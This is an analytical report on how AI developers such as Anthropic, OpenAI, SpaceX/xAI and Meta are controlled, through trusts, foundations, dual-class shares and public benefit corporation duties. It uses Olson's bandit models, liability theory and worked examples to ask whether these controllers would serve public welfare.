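# Whether the owners, trusts and foundations that control AI companies can serve public welfare

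## Who controls an AI company and who profits from it

Corporate governance is the set of legal arrangements that determine who chooses a company's leaders, what goals they must pursue, and who receives its profits. These arrangements are similar at most large companies but different at several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board of directors. A charity controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk holds the deciding votes at SpaceX, the rocket maker that bought his AI company xAI in 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg holds them at Meta, which owns Facebook.

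Anthropic and OpenAI present their arrangements as a protection for the public. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain the reasoning behind it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and they acknowledged that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. They therefore looked for a restraint inside the company. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), claims in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Neither account is independent, so both need checking against the legal documents and what the companies do.

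The standard for that check is public welfare, meaning the well-being of everyone a company's conduct affects, including people who neither own it nor buy from it. Citizens can vote out a government and customers can take their money elsewhere, but someone who loses a job to an AI system, or whose hospital is attacked with one, may have no dealings with the developer. The question is whether people in that position can rely on a private controller to do what is good for them when they cannot remove it.

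### Shares, directors and what directors owe

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Investors receive shares in exchange for their money. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote on who runs the company (a control right) and a portion of whatever the company earns or sells for (a cash-flow right).

Shareholders do not manage the business themselves but elect a board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Whoever can choose or remove the majority of the directors therefore ultimately decides who runs the company, and that person or body is called the "controller". The controller's power over the chief executive is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario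 Amodei, so it would have to act by replacing directors.

Directors have legal duties that limit their freedom to do what they, or the people who elected them, want. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interest ahead of their own. Judges give directors who meet both duties wide discretion, so a board does not breach them by overpaying for a purchase it studied and believed in.

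Courts intervene when directors breach their duty of loyalty. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) describes the best-known recent case. In 2024 a judge cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Musk's car company, Tesla, had awarded him in 2018, because the judge found that the board had not been independent of him. Musk later won a ruling that restored the pay. Enforcement can therefore be slow and uncertain even when the sum is enormous and the claimants are shareholders, whom the duty exists to protect. Outsiders are in a weaker position. A neighbour whom the company injures may be able to sue it for damages, but she cannot sue its directors for giving her interests too little thought.

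An ordinary company's board may treat neighbours, staff and customers generously if it can explain how this ultimately serves shareholders. The public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, loosens that requirement. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the Delaware statute, which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company materially affects and against a public benefit named in its founding document.

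### Votes without profits

A company can give some shares more votes than others without giving them a larger share of the profits. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100, each with ten votes, and the public owns 900, each with one. The founder has 1,000 votes to the public's 900, so she wins every election with 52.6% of the vote while receiving 10% of the profits. SpaceX uses the same ten-to-one ratio, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

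Share structures that separate votes from profits used to be unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic has an extreme version of this structure, in which a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits.

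Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million ordinary shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, an offering worth $81.3 billion. Investors bought them even though Anthropic had told them in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. So a company can raise very large sums from the public without giving the public control, at least while buyers expect it to grow fast. One sale at the height of a boom does not show how long a company could keep doing this once growth slows.

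Separating votes from profits also changes how much a decision costs the person who makes it. If the founder with 10% of the profits spends $1 million of the company's money, she loses $100,000 and the other shareholders lose the remaining $900,000. She pays the same small share whether the money serves the public, feeds her vanity or is wasted through bad judgement, and outsiders can't tell from the voting arrangements alone which to expect.

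Stock exchanges relax their rules for companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq calls these "controlled companies". According to Dastin and colleagues, they need not have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and director nominations. They must still have an independent audit committee. Meta qualifies for the exemption but has kept a mostly independent board. Anthropic also qualifies, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

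### Trusts, charities and stewards

A trust, like a founder, can hold a controlling vote. In a common kind of trust, a grandmother might transfer a house to her solicitor to hold for her grandson until he turns 21. The solicitor becomes the legal owner and can let or sell the house, but he must do so for the boy's benefit, and the boy can take him to court if he does not. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust, a rarer kind that exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people, so nobody has an obvious personal reason to go to court.

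A charity can also hold voting control of a company. The founder of the Danish brewer Carlsberg set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and the foundation controls the brewery and spends its share of the earnings on scientific research and other public purposes. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns a stake in it that Taylor valued at about $130 billion in October 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027.

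This report uses "owner-steward" for someone who keeps control personally and says they hold it for something beyond themselves. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who vote the 50.1% share jointly through a company called the Founder LLC, are an example. Anthropic's filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Controllers may claim to be stewards sincerely, cynically or by habit.

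A steward can still have money at risk. Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of that holding. A founder who keeps the pledge would still own about $4 billion in shares at that price.

The table covers six developers as of December 2026, and any entry based on earlier information is dated. The figure for Musk's votes comes from Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and the count of Anthropic's board seats comes from The Tech Portal. Alphabet is Google's parent company. DeepSeek is a privately held Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund.

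| Company | Who elects the directors | Who takes the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven; the Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote for the other three | Holders of Class A and Class N shares, among them the public, the founders, Amazon and Google |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation (October 2025) | Shareholders in OpenAI Group PBC, of which the Foundation is one |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk, with 85% of the votes (May 2026) | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
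| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes (April 2026) | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes (2025) | All shareholders, including holders of a class without votes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder and majority owner (2025) | Liang and the company's other private owners |

These formal rights can be misleading. The Trust controls Anthropic by the definition above, because it elects four of the seven directors. But the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together.

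### Three reasons a controller might serve the public

Economists call a gain or harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a cement works covers a nearby town in dust. A $1 million filter would save the townspeople $3 million in medical bills, cleaning and damaged paintwork. The filter is worth buying if everyone's costs and benefits are counted. But the company would pay the whole cost and receive none of the benefit, so a board that looks only at the company's accounts won't buy it.

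A government can correct this from outside with a rule, a tax or a right to compensation. The alternative is for the people in charge to internalise the harm, meaning that they bear it themselves or weigh it as if they did. That might happen in three distinct ways, which companies tend to treat as one.

A controller has a **stake** in public welfare when she gains as the public gains. Suppose the founder from the earlier example, with her 10% of the profits, runs the cement works and also owns a tenth of the houses in town. The filter costs her $100,000 as a shareholder and saves her $300,000 as a landlord, so she will order it even without kindness or legal pressure. If she owned one house in a hundred, she would save only $30,000 and leave the dust unfiltered. Her decision depends on how her share of the harm compares with her share of the cost. A sole owner of the works with the same tenth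 of the houses would have to pay the full $1 million to save $300,000, and would refuse.

A controller has a stake in public welfare if it gains when the public gains. Taylor argues that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's holding will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. That may well be true, but it means that the public gains when the Foundation gains, not the reverse. A charity that owned a cement works and gave its dividends to the local hospital would still have less to give after buying a filter to catch the dust. It would have a financial reason to leave the dust in the air, and would need some other reason to buy the filter.

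A board can also give an executive a financial stake in an outcome by tying pay to it. According to Dastin and colleagues, SpaceX's filing lists a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people among the vesting goals for share awards. Such an incentive can lead an executive to look beyond short-term profit. Whether it leads him to serve public welfare depends on who sets the target, and the public did not set SpaceX's.

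A legal duty can require the people in charge to take outsiders into account, whether or not they gain by it. If the cement works were a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors would have to weigh the health of the town's residents against the million at stake for shareholders. The advantage of a legal duty is that it doesn't depend on what anyone owns or on their character, but it does depend on how much the wording demands and who can go to court to enforce it. A duty to "balance" interests doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board could consider the dust carefully, decide against the filter and arguably have complied.

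A company can put people with no financial stake, chosen for their judgement, in charge, or give them the power to choose who is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's members as people who are meant to have no financial stake in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety, public policy and national security. In the cement town, a retired doctor and a few respected neighbours would elect most of the board. They would be chosen because they would lose no money if the company bought the filter.

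They would also lose no money if it did not buy one. Selection removes the interest that a stake relies on and depends instead on the conscience, knowledge and nerve of the people selected. It therefore matters a great deal who selects them. Anthropic chose its first trustees, and Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees in office appoint their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

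A single company can combine all three. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, the Trust's members are selected for the role, and the founders own billions of dollars' worth of shares. These groups could disagree about a safety measure that would eliminate a year's growth. The founders could lose a fortune on paper, while the trustees would have no money at stake, and the law would probably let the directors decide either way.

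## When a controller gains from what benefits the public

The cement works founder who owned a tenth of the houses in town bought the filter because the dust was costing her money. People have long asked whether they can rely on the same motive in a king, who has far more power, and economists have worked out a fairly exact answer. That answer also applies to companies, with some changes. The largest change is needed because a company can cause more harm than its owners could ever pay for.

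### Bandits who settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the American economist Olson (1993) took his question from a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government. The villager reasoned that a king owns his country and will therefore look after it, as a homeowner fixes bad wiring. Olson disliked the conclusion but thought the argument had some merit.

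Olson compared two kinds of bandit to explain why a ruler might gain from benefiting his subjects. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect to lose everything stop planting and building, and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other robbers out. He gains more by taking only part of the harvest each year, because farmers who keep the rest will go on farming. He will also pay for roads or a police force if they raise the harvest enough. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but fought the roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to them.

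Olson called a stake of this kind an "encompassing interest", because its holder gains when the whole society prospers. The settled bandit is no kinder than the roving one and still takes as much as he can, but he stops raising the tax when a higher rate would shrink the harvest so much that he would collect less. Olson compared him to a rancher, who waters and protects his cattle because he profits from them.

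### How much a ruler provides

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a model. Let G be what the ruler spends on public goods such as roads and courts, and Y(G) the income the country could produce with them if taxes did not reduce work or investment. The ruler takes a share t of income. People work and invest less when taxes are high, so actual income is only a fraction r(t) of potential income, or r(t)·Y(G). After paying for G, the ruler keeps t·r(t)·Y(G) − G.

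The ruler keeps spending until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar in tax, which happens where t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1. (Y′(G) is the extra potential income from one more dollar of G.) At the same tax rate, society as a whole would gain from more spending until r(t)·Y′(G) = 1, because it receives all of the extra income and the ruler receives only his share. In Olson's example, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in income stops when his last dollar raises national income by three dollars, so he turns down every project that would return two dollars for each dollar spent.

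A simplified case shows how quickly the shortfall grows. Suppose taxes discourage nobody, so r = 1, and Y = 20√G. The best level for society is G = 100, where another dollar of public goods adds exactly one dollar of income. The table shows how much rulers with different shares would provide.

| Ruler's share of income | Spending on public goods | National income | Ruler's surplus | What subjects keep |
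|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 50 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 150 | 56.25 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

If the ruler's share rises from a quarter to a half, he spends four times as much on public goods, and his subjects end up better off even though their tax rate doubles. Raising his share above a half still makes the country richer, but it makes the subjects poorer.

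Rulers also choose the tax rate. If taxes didn't discourage people from producing, a selfish ruler would take everything. Suppose, more realistically, that the share of potential income people still produce at tax rate t is r(t) = 1 − t, so a 30% tax destroys 30% of potential income. The ruler's revenue then peaks at a rate of 50%. He spends 6.25 on public goods and his subjects keep 12.5. A government that cared only about the subjects would charge 25%, spend all the revenue (about 14) on public goods and leave them with about 42. The ruler in this example has a large and secure stake in the country, but his subjects still get less than a third of what they would have under that government.

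Azfar and McGuire (2001) explain in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* why the gap is so wide. Cutting a tax slightly below the rate that maximises revenue would cost the ruler almost nothing and would raise production. A public-spirited government would make that cut, but the ruler has no reason to. Likewise, if a company with little competition charges the price that maximises its profit, a small price cut would help its customers and cost it almost nothing, but the company has no financial reason to make one.

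The model gives a more hopeful result when rulers also earn a living. Suppose the tax rate that maximises revenue is one third, and a majority of voters earns a third of the country's income by working and trading. At that rate, the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. An autocrat loses a dollar of revenue from that shrinkage and breaks even. The majority loses the same dollar of revenue and another dollar of earnings, so it will choose a lower rate. McGuire and Olson call a majority with a big enough share of market earnings a "super-encompassing" interest. They prove that it treats everyone well because its members live off the same economy as everyone else: it takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods.

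But generous public spending is poor evidence that a ruler takes little. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) extended the model to let people choose how much they work, and found that a ruler who takes more can sometimes also provide more public goods, because heavy taxes have shrunk the tax base so much that he spends to restore it.

### Equal shares of benefit and harm

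A company has no army, its customers can leave, and a legislature can tax or regulate it, so its controller cannot extract money from people the way Olson's autocrat does. But most companies also have a much smaller stake in society than an autocrat has. Olson reasoned that because a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until each dollar it wins costs society about a hundred.

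An AI company often has to decide whether to release a system now or hold it back for more testing, and its controller must consider its own share of both the benefits and the harm. Suppose that waiting six months would cost the public $100 billion in delayed benefits but lower the chance of a $10 trillion harm. (These figures and the shares that follow are invented.) Lowering that chance by one percentage point would prevent $100 billion of harm on average, which equals the cost of waiting. The public should wait if the chance would fall by more than one point.

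A controller who receives 10% of the benefits and would suffer 5% of the harm weighs the decision differently. Waiting costs her $10 billion, and each percentage point cut from the chance of harm is worth $5 billion to her, so she waits only if the chance would fall by more than two points. If it would fall by 1.5 points, she releases a system that the public would want her to hold back. If she would suffer 20% of the harm, each point is worth $20 billion to her, and she waits if the chance would fall by more than half a point. She would then wait mistakenly for a reduction of 0.7 points, because the public would give up $100 billion in benefits to prevent $70 billion in expected harm.

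In general, her threshold is the public's threshold multiplied by her share of the benefits and divided by her share of the harm. She ranks the options as the public does only if the two shares are equal. They don't have to be large, so a controller with 0.01% of each would also wait for anything above one point. But she would then have only $10 million at stake, and a wish to be first or dislike of a rival could easily outweigh that.

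The shares would also have to match for every decision she makes, which is hard to imagine. A developer might keep a good part of the value its coding tools create for the businesses that buy them, but very little of the value of a medical discovery that anyone can copy. It might go bankrupt if its system carried out a cyberattack, but lose nothing from a slow loss of jobs across the economy.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American companies captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from new technology. A 2004 version of the study put the fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. By Olson's reasoning, a company that keeps 2.2% of a benefit and pays its whole cost will stop investing when another dollar would still bring society about $45 in benefits.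 But Nordhaus measured an average over a whole economy, and a developer with few serious rivals could keep much more.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Shareholders in a company have limited liability. If the company owes more than it owns, they lose the value of their shares, but people it has harmed normally can't claim the shareholders' houses and savings. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how such a cap affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 as if it would cost him $30,000, because he can't pay more than he has. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

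If a developer worth $1 trillion caused a $10 trillion harm, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it, even if the courts compensated the victims in full. They would also have no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeded $1 trillion. A safety measure that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public $8 trillion without saving the shareholders anything.

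A developer with limited liability can still be more cautious than the public if it keeps only a small share of the benefits. If it keeps 2.2% of the $100 billion that a six-month wait would delay, waiting costs it $2.2 billion and protects $1 trillion. It should then wait whenever doing so lowers the risk of disaster by more than 0.22 percentage points. But the developer becomes less cautious than the public if it expects to escape most of the blame. Suppose it thinks that only one disaster in ten would bring it down, because investigators often can't trace the cause or courts won't hold it liable. Its threshold then rises to 2.2 points. A race with other developers raises the threshold further, because losing a sale to a rival hurts the developer far more than it hurts the public.

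Legal rules can narrow the gap. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the negligence rule works better on a company that cannot pay in full, because taking proper care frees it from all liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes having to pay less likely. Insurance can help if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes and charge accordingly. Shavell noted that an insurer might not see how well a nuclear plant trains its operators, and the care that goes into training an AI system may be at least as hard to judge from outside.

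A company with few assets has little reason to buy full liability insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell (2005) therefore examined rules that would require people to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they engage in a dangerous activity. The required assets or insurance could cover the losses from a large accident, but almost certainly no insurer could provide a $10 trillion policy.

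Capped losses can lead a company to take too much care as well as too little. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes how this can happen with precautions that make an accident less likely. If an accident bankrupted the company, its victims would have collected the money it spent on these precautions, so the company bears only part of their cost and may spend too much. This never happens with precautions that only make an accident smaller, which are the kind that would matter most in a catastrophe.

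Some harms would reach a controller directly rather than through her company's accounts. A disaster that killed people at random would threaten her and her children as much as anyone, and limited liability would not protect them. But sharing the danger equally does not align her interests with the public's unless her potential gains are also similar. If a release carried a 1% chance of killing everybody, someone who stood to gain only slightly cheaper software would refuse it, while a founder who stood to gain $20 billion and a place in history might accept it, even knowing that her own life was at stake.

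An Anthropic co-founder who honours the pledge to give away 80% of her shares keeps a fifth of the profit from an early release and bears a fifth of the loss if the company collapses. The ratio of profit to loss stays the same, so on money alone her threshold for releasing early does not change. Her reputation and her own safety now matter more relative to the money, however, which should make her somewhat more careful.

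### How long the controller expects to stay

A ruler has a stake in his country only while he rules it. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, as a roving bandit would. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want their king to live long, and Olson thought this helped to explain why so many societies let kings pass the throne to sons of no particular talent.

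Suppose a company can spend 1 today on safety research that will bring in 0.1 a year forever, starting next year. Money that arrives later is worth less, so at a discount rate of 5% that income is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2.0 today, which is twice what a permanent holder would spend. For someone who will leave after eight years and receive nothing afterwards, the income is worth only 0.65, so she declines. She would need to expect to stay about fifteen years for the research to pay for itself.

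Unlike kings, shareholders can sell their stake. After eight years, a buyer who understood the research would pay 2.0 for the income still to come, which is worth 1.35 today. Added to the 0.65 from the first eight years, that gives the owner the full 2.0. If buyers see no value in the research, the owner gets only the 0.65. The ability to sell can therefore give owners a reason to plan beyond their own tenure, but only if outsiders can recognise a good investment. Safety research is hard for them to judge because much of its value lies in accidents that never happen. Trustees and salaried directors have no stake to sell, so they need some other reason to look beyond their own terms.

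A controller with a long horizon may try to entrench itself. *CORE Econ's Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, a textbook chapter, models a selfish elite that maximises the total it can expect to collect before its own citizens or another country remove it. Such an elite can collect more by governing better or by making itself harder to remove. We can't calculate which of these a lasting controller will choose, though the history of long-lived owners such as the Danish foundations offers some evidence.

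### Shareholders who own a little of everything

If a controller's stake is too narrow, one remedy could be to give control to investors who own a piece of the whole economy. Many such investors already exist. A large pension fund, for example, may hold shares in thousands of companies. Suppose it owns 1% of each, and one of them adopts a practice that earns it $1 billion and costs the others $3 billion. The fund gains $10 million and loses $30 million, so it has a financial reason to oppose the practice, while a founder with all her wealth in that one company has a financial reason to continue it.

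James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, took a version of this argument to the Delaware Court of Chancery. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, he claimed that Meta's directors had breached their duties by pursuing only Meta's value. He argued that most of its shareholders held diversified portfolios, which suffered from the damage Meta did elsewhere, whereas Zuckerberg had most of his wealth in Meta. The court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, regardless of what else they own.

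Diversified investors can still vote and lobby for restraint, and the ruling does not stop a board from listening to them. But at Meta and SpaceX the founder can outvote them, and Anthropic has told its public shareholders to expect much the same. Founders' control of the votes therefore prevents the shareholders whose financial interest is closest to the public's from imposing restraint.

Even so, a fund that owned 1% of everything would be a flawed guardian of public welfare, because its encompassing interest covers only the economy's profits. It would have reason to oppose a race between AI developers that could end in disaster, but also to oppose price competition between them. If a new AI system allowed every company to cut wages, the fund would gain at the expense of people who live on wages and own no shares.

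Shareholders may also care about something besides their portfolios. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales based *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) on this idea. Milton Friedman had argued that a company should make as much money as it legally can and leave its shareholders to do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales replied that this works only if shareholders can do the same good just as cheaply on their own. In the cement town they can't, because shareholders who received the filter's $1 million cost as a dividend would need $3 million to compensate the town. Shareholders who care about the town should want the company to buy the filter, and Hart and Zingales proposed letting them vote on such questions.

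Small shareholders need less concern for the public than large ones do to support a measure like the filter. A woman who owns 0.1% of the cement works pays $1,000 toward the filter, which spares the town $3 million in losses. If her vote decides the matter, she will choose the filter as long as she values preventing a dollar of the townspeople's losses at more than about a thirtieth of a cent. A sole owner, who would pay the full $1 million, would have to value it at more than 33 cents.

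Yet Hart and Zingales also described an "amoral drift" that threatens companies with many small owners. A bidder who plans to scrap the filter can offer slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder thinks that her own refusal won't stop the takeover, so she sells, and the new owner scraps the filter. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse such a bid, but can also outvote well-meaning shareholders. Which effect matters more depends on what the founder wants.

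### Mill, Macaulay and what people want

All the calculations so far assume that controllers pursue money and know what will make them money. The Scottish philosopher James Mill made a similar assumption in his *Essay on Government* (1820). He argued that people with power will always use it to take from people without it, so a community is safe only if its rulers' interests are identical with its own. He wanted an elected body to keep those interests identical. But he also used this idea to argue that women could be denied the vote without harm, because the interests of almost all women were included in those of their fathers or husbands.

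Thomas Babington Macaulay, later a famous historian, attacked the essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He found the claim about women absurd, because men had treated women as servants or property over most of the world and most of history. He also objected that Mill had dismissed the interests of half of humanity without offering a single fact. The same objection applies to any controller who says that she shares the public's interest. The people she speaks for have usually had no chance to disagree, and she is badly placed to notice if she is wrong.

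Macaulay also anticipated Olson's stationary bandit, but the idea did not reassure him. He granted that a Turkish pasha who held office for a long time would gain by letting his subjects grow rich. But he observed that rulers had plundered their subjects anyway, and that some, such as Louis XIV, had lived to regret it. A ruler's interest in good government restrains him only if he sees it and has the patience to act on it.

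His deeper complaint was that Mill's premise explained nothing. If "self-interest" means whatever a person happens to want, then people follow it by definition, and the premise can't predict what they will do. If it means wealth or safety, the premise has content but is often false. *Marginal Revolution's Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises the same doubt about Olson: Stalin and Mao both fit his description of a stationary bandit, but neither behaved much like an owner maximising his profit. Olson admitted that rational self-interest was a caricature. He thought the greatest harms of autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and he gave the Soviet Union as an example.

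The objection matters for AI companies because few of their leaders seem to care mainly about money. Musk's pay at SpaceX depends partly on a colony on Mars, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Such people may be willing to lose billions for the public's sake, but they may be just as willing to do so for an idea the public does not share. An estimate of how much stock they own is a weak guide to whether they would do either.

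### Rulers who prefer power to growth

Olson's ruler wants his country to prosper because he expects to stay in power and tax it. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rulers block new technology, even when growth would bring in more tax, if they fear that it will strengthen their opponents and might lead to their own removal. The monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the early nineteenth century partly because they feared the workers and merchants who would come with them.

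Their model predicts that rulers are most likely to block growth when they are moderately secure, because they are then strong enough to obstruct change and insecure enough to want to. A ruler whom nobody can threaten has no need to block growth, and one who faces strong rivals can't risk falling behind them.

Debs (2010) describes a similar pattern in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, though his argument is different. He argues that a dictator may fear capable officials most, since they could use a record of success to replace him. Mobutu, who ruled Zaire for over thirty years, moved officials around and gave them short, uncertain terms. This stopped them from building a following but also gave them an incentive to steal while they could. Debs contrasts this with work by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, who found that autocracies grow faster when the clique around the leader can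 replace him without losing its own position. On that evidence, a company's founders would serve the public better if their colleagues could remove one of them without losing their own positions.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lecture 2*, gives three reasons why a ruling elite might impose a harmful tax on the middle class: to raise revenue, to make labour or other inputs cheaper for its own businesses, or to weaken a political rival. An elite that wants only revenue will not raise the tax above the rate that brings in the most, but one that wants to weaken a rival may do so and accept the lost revenue.

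An AI company can face this kind of choice over outside supervision. Suppose a law allowing a public body to halt dangerous releases would be worth $50 billion to the public and would barely affect the company's profits. A controller who received a tenth of the public's gains would get $5 billion. She might still fight the law because it would take the final decision away from her, and she may think no one else can be trusted with it. Her stake in public welfare gives her a reason to accept good policy, but not enough reason to accept a check on herself unless the check is worth more to her than control.

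Whether a leader gains from serving the public also depends on how many people he has to please. *Policy failure and political survival* (2020) models leaders who stay in office with the support of a "winning coalition". When the coalition is large, rewarding each member privately is too expensive, and leaders do better by providing public goods. When it is small, they favour the few people they depend on. A chief executive who needs the goodwill of a few co-founders, trustees and major investors is like a leader with a very small coalition. He may serve the public well, but only if those few people want him to.

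### More income, less welfare

The ruler in the table who takes 100% of income is the most efficient by McGuire and Olson's measure. He provides exactly the public goods that society wants and makes total income as large as possible, but his subjects have nothing. Having a stake in everything a country produces therefore doesn't necessarily give a ruler a stake in the welfare of its people.

The same gap remains, in a milder form, even if a controller meets the equal-shares condition exactly. Suppose she receives a tenth of all gains and bears a tenth of all losses. She can build either a system that would add $100 billion to the incomes of people who earn $100,000 a year or one that would add $20 billion to the incomes of people who earn $10,000. She would get $10 billion from the first and $2 billion from the second, so she builds the first. But economists often assume that an extra dollar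 is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and on that assumption the second system would do twice as much good.

Harms raise the same difficulty. If the controller values a life by what the victim would have earned, or could have paid to avoid the risk, she will count a poor person's death as a smaller loss than a rich person's. Some people will hardly count at all. Olson's ruler leaves his subjects enough to live on because their work brings him revenue. That reason doesn't apply to people who are too old or ill to work, and it would no longer apply to the rest if machines did the work.

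## The legal duty of a public benefit corporation

A controller who gains too little from public welfare may neglect it, so some companies also put a legal duty on their directors by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware has offered this form since 2013. The rules are in the eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

Many other states offer a similar form called the benefit corporation. B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies, developed it before the PBC existed (Brakman Reiser 2026, *A Tall Order*). A benefit corporation must aim at a "general public benefit", whereas a Delaware PBC must name a specific one.

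### The benefit and the balance

A PBC is a for-profit company, and ordinary corporate law applies to it except where the subchapter adds to or changes that law. Its charter, or founding document, must declare that it is a PBC and name at least one public benefit. A public benefit is defined very broadly as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such, including artistic, religious and scientific effects. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became a PBC in 2021. The benefits it chose were making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs where it operates, which almost any successful software company could claim to do. Anthropic and OpenAI name benefits to humanity as a whole, which are more ambitious but harder to measure.

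Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the named benefit. The people affected usually far outnumber those the named benefit would help, because the company can harm people in ways unrelated to that benefit. The section does not assign weights to the three or set a minimum for any of them.

The law also protects the directors, who satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) cites a Delaware judge who thought that honest, careful and disinterested people would rarely, if ever, fail a similar test for wasteful business deals.

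Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with $20 billion in shares can vote on a safety measure that would lower their price. Unless a director has a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a company can spare its directors almost any personal financial cost for balancing badly.

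### Releasing a disputed model

Suppose a PBC's board must decide whether to release a new AI model now or test it for six more months, and that waiting would cost shareholders $8 billion. (All figures here are invented.) The company's safety staff see a 2% chance that the model, if released now, would help someone carry out a cyberattack costing the public $500 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion. An outside laboratory puts the chance at 0.2%, an expected loss of $1 billion. Assume the extra testing would remove the danger, and ignore what customers would lose by waiting.

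The directors read both reports, question the people who wrote them and vote to release the model because they find the laboratory more convincing. The release is lawful because the directors were informed, none of them had a conflict of interest, and a sensible person could agree with their decision. If they had believed the safety staff and waited, a shareholder could have sued over the lost $8 billion, but a court would apply the same tests and the shareholder would probably lose.

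Even if everyone accepted the 2% estimate, that would not settle what the board must do. Waiting would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and cost shareholders $8 billion. But a board that counted a dollar for shareholders as worth slightly more than $1.25 for anyone else would still release the model, and the statute does not rule out that weighting.

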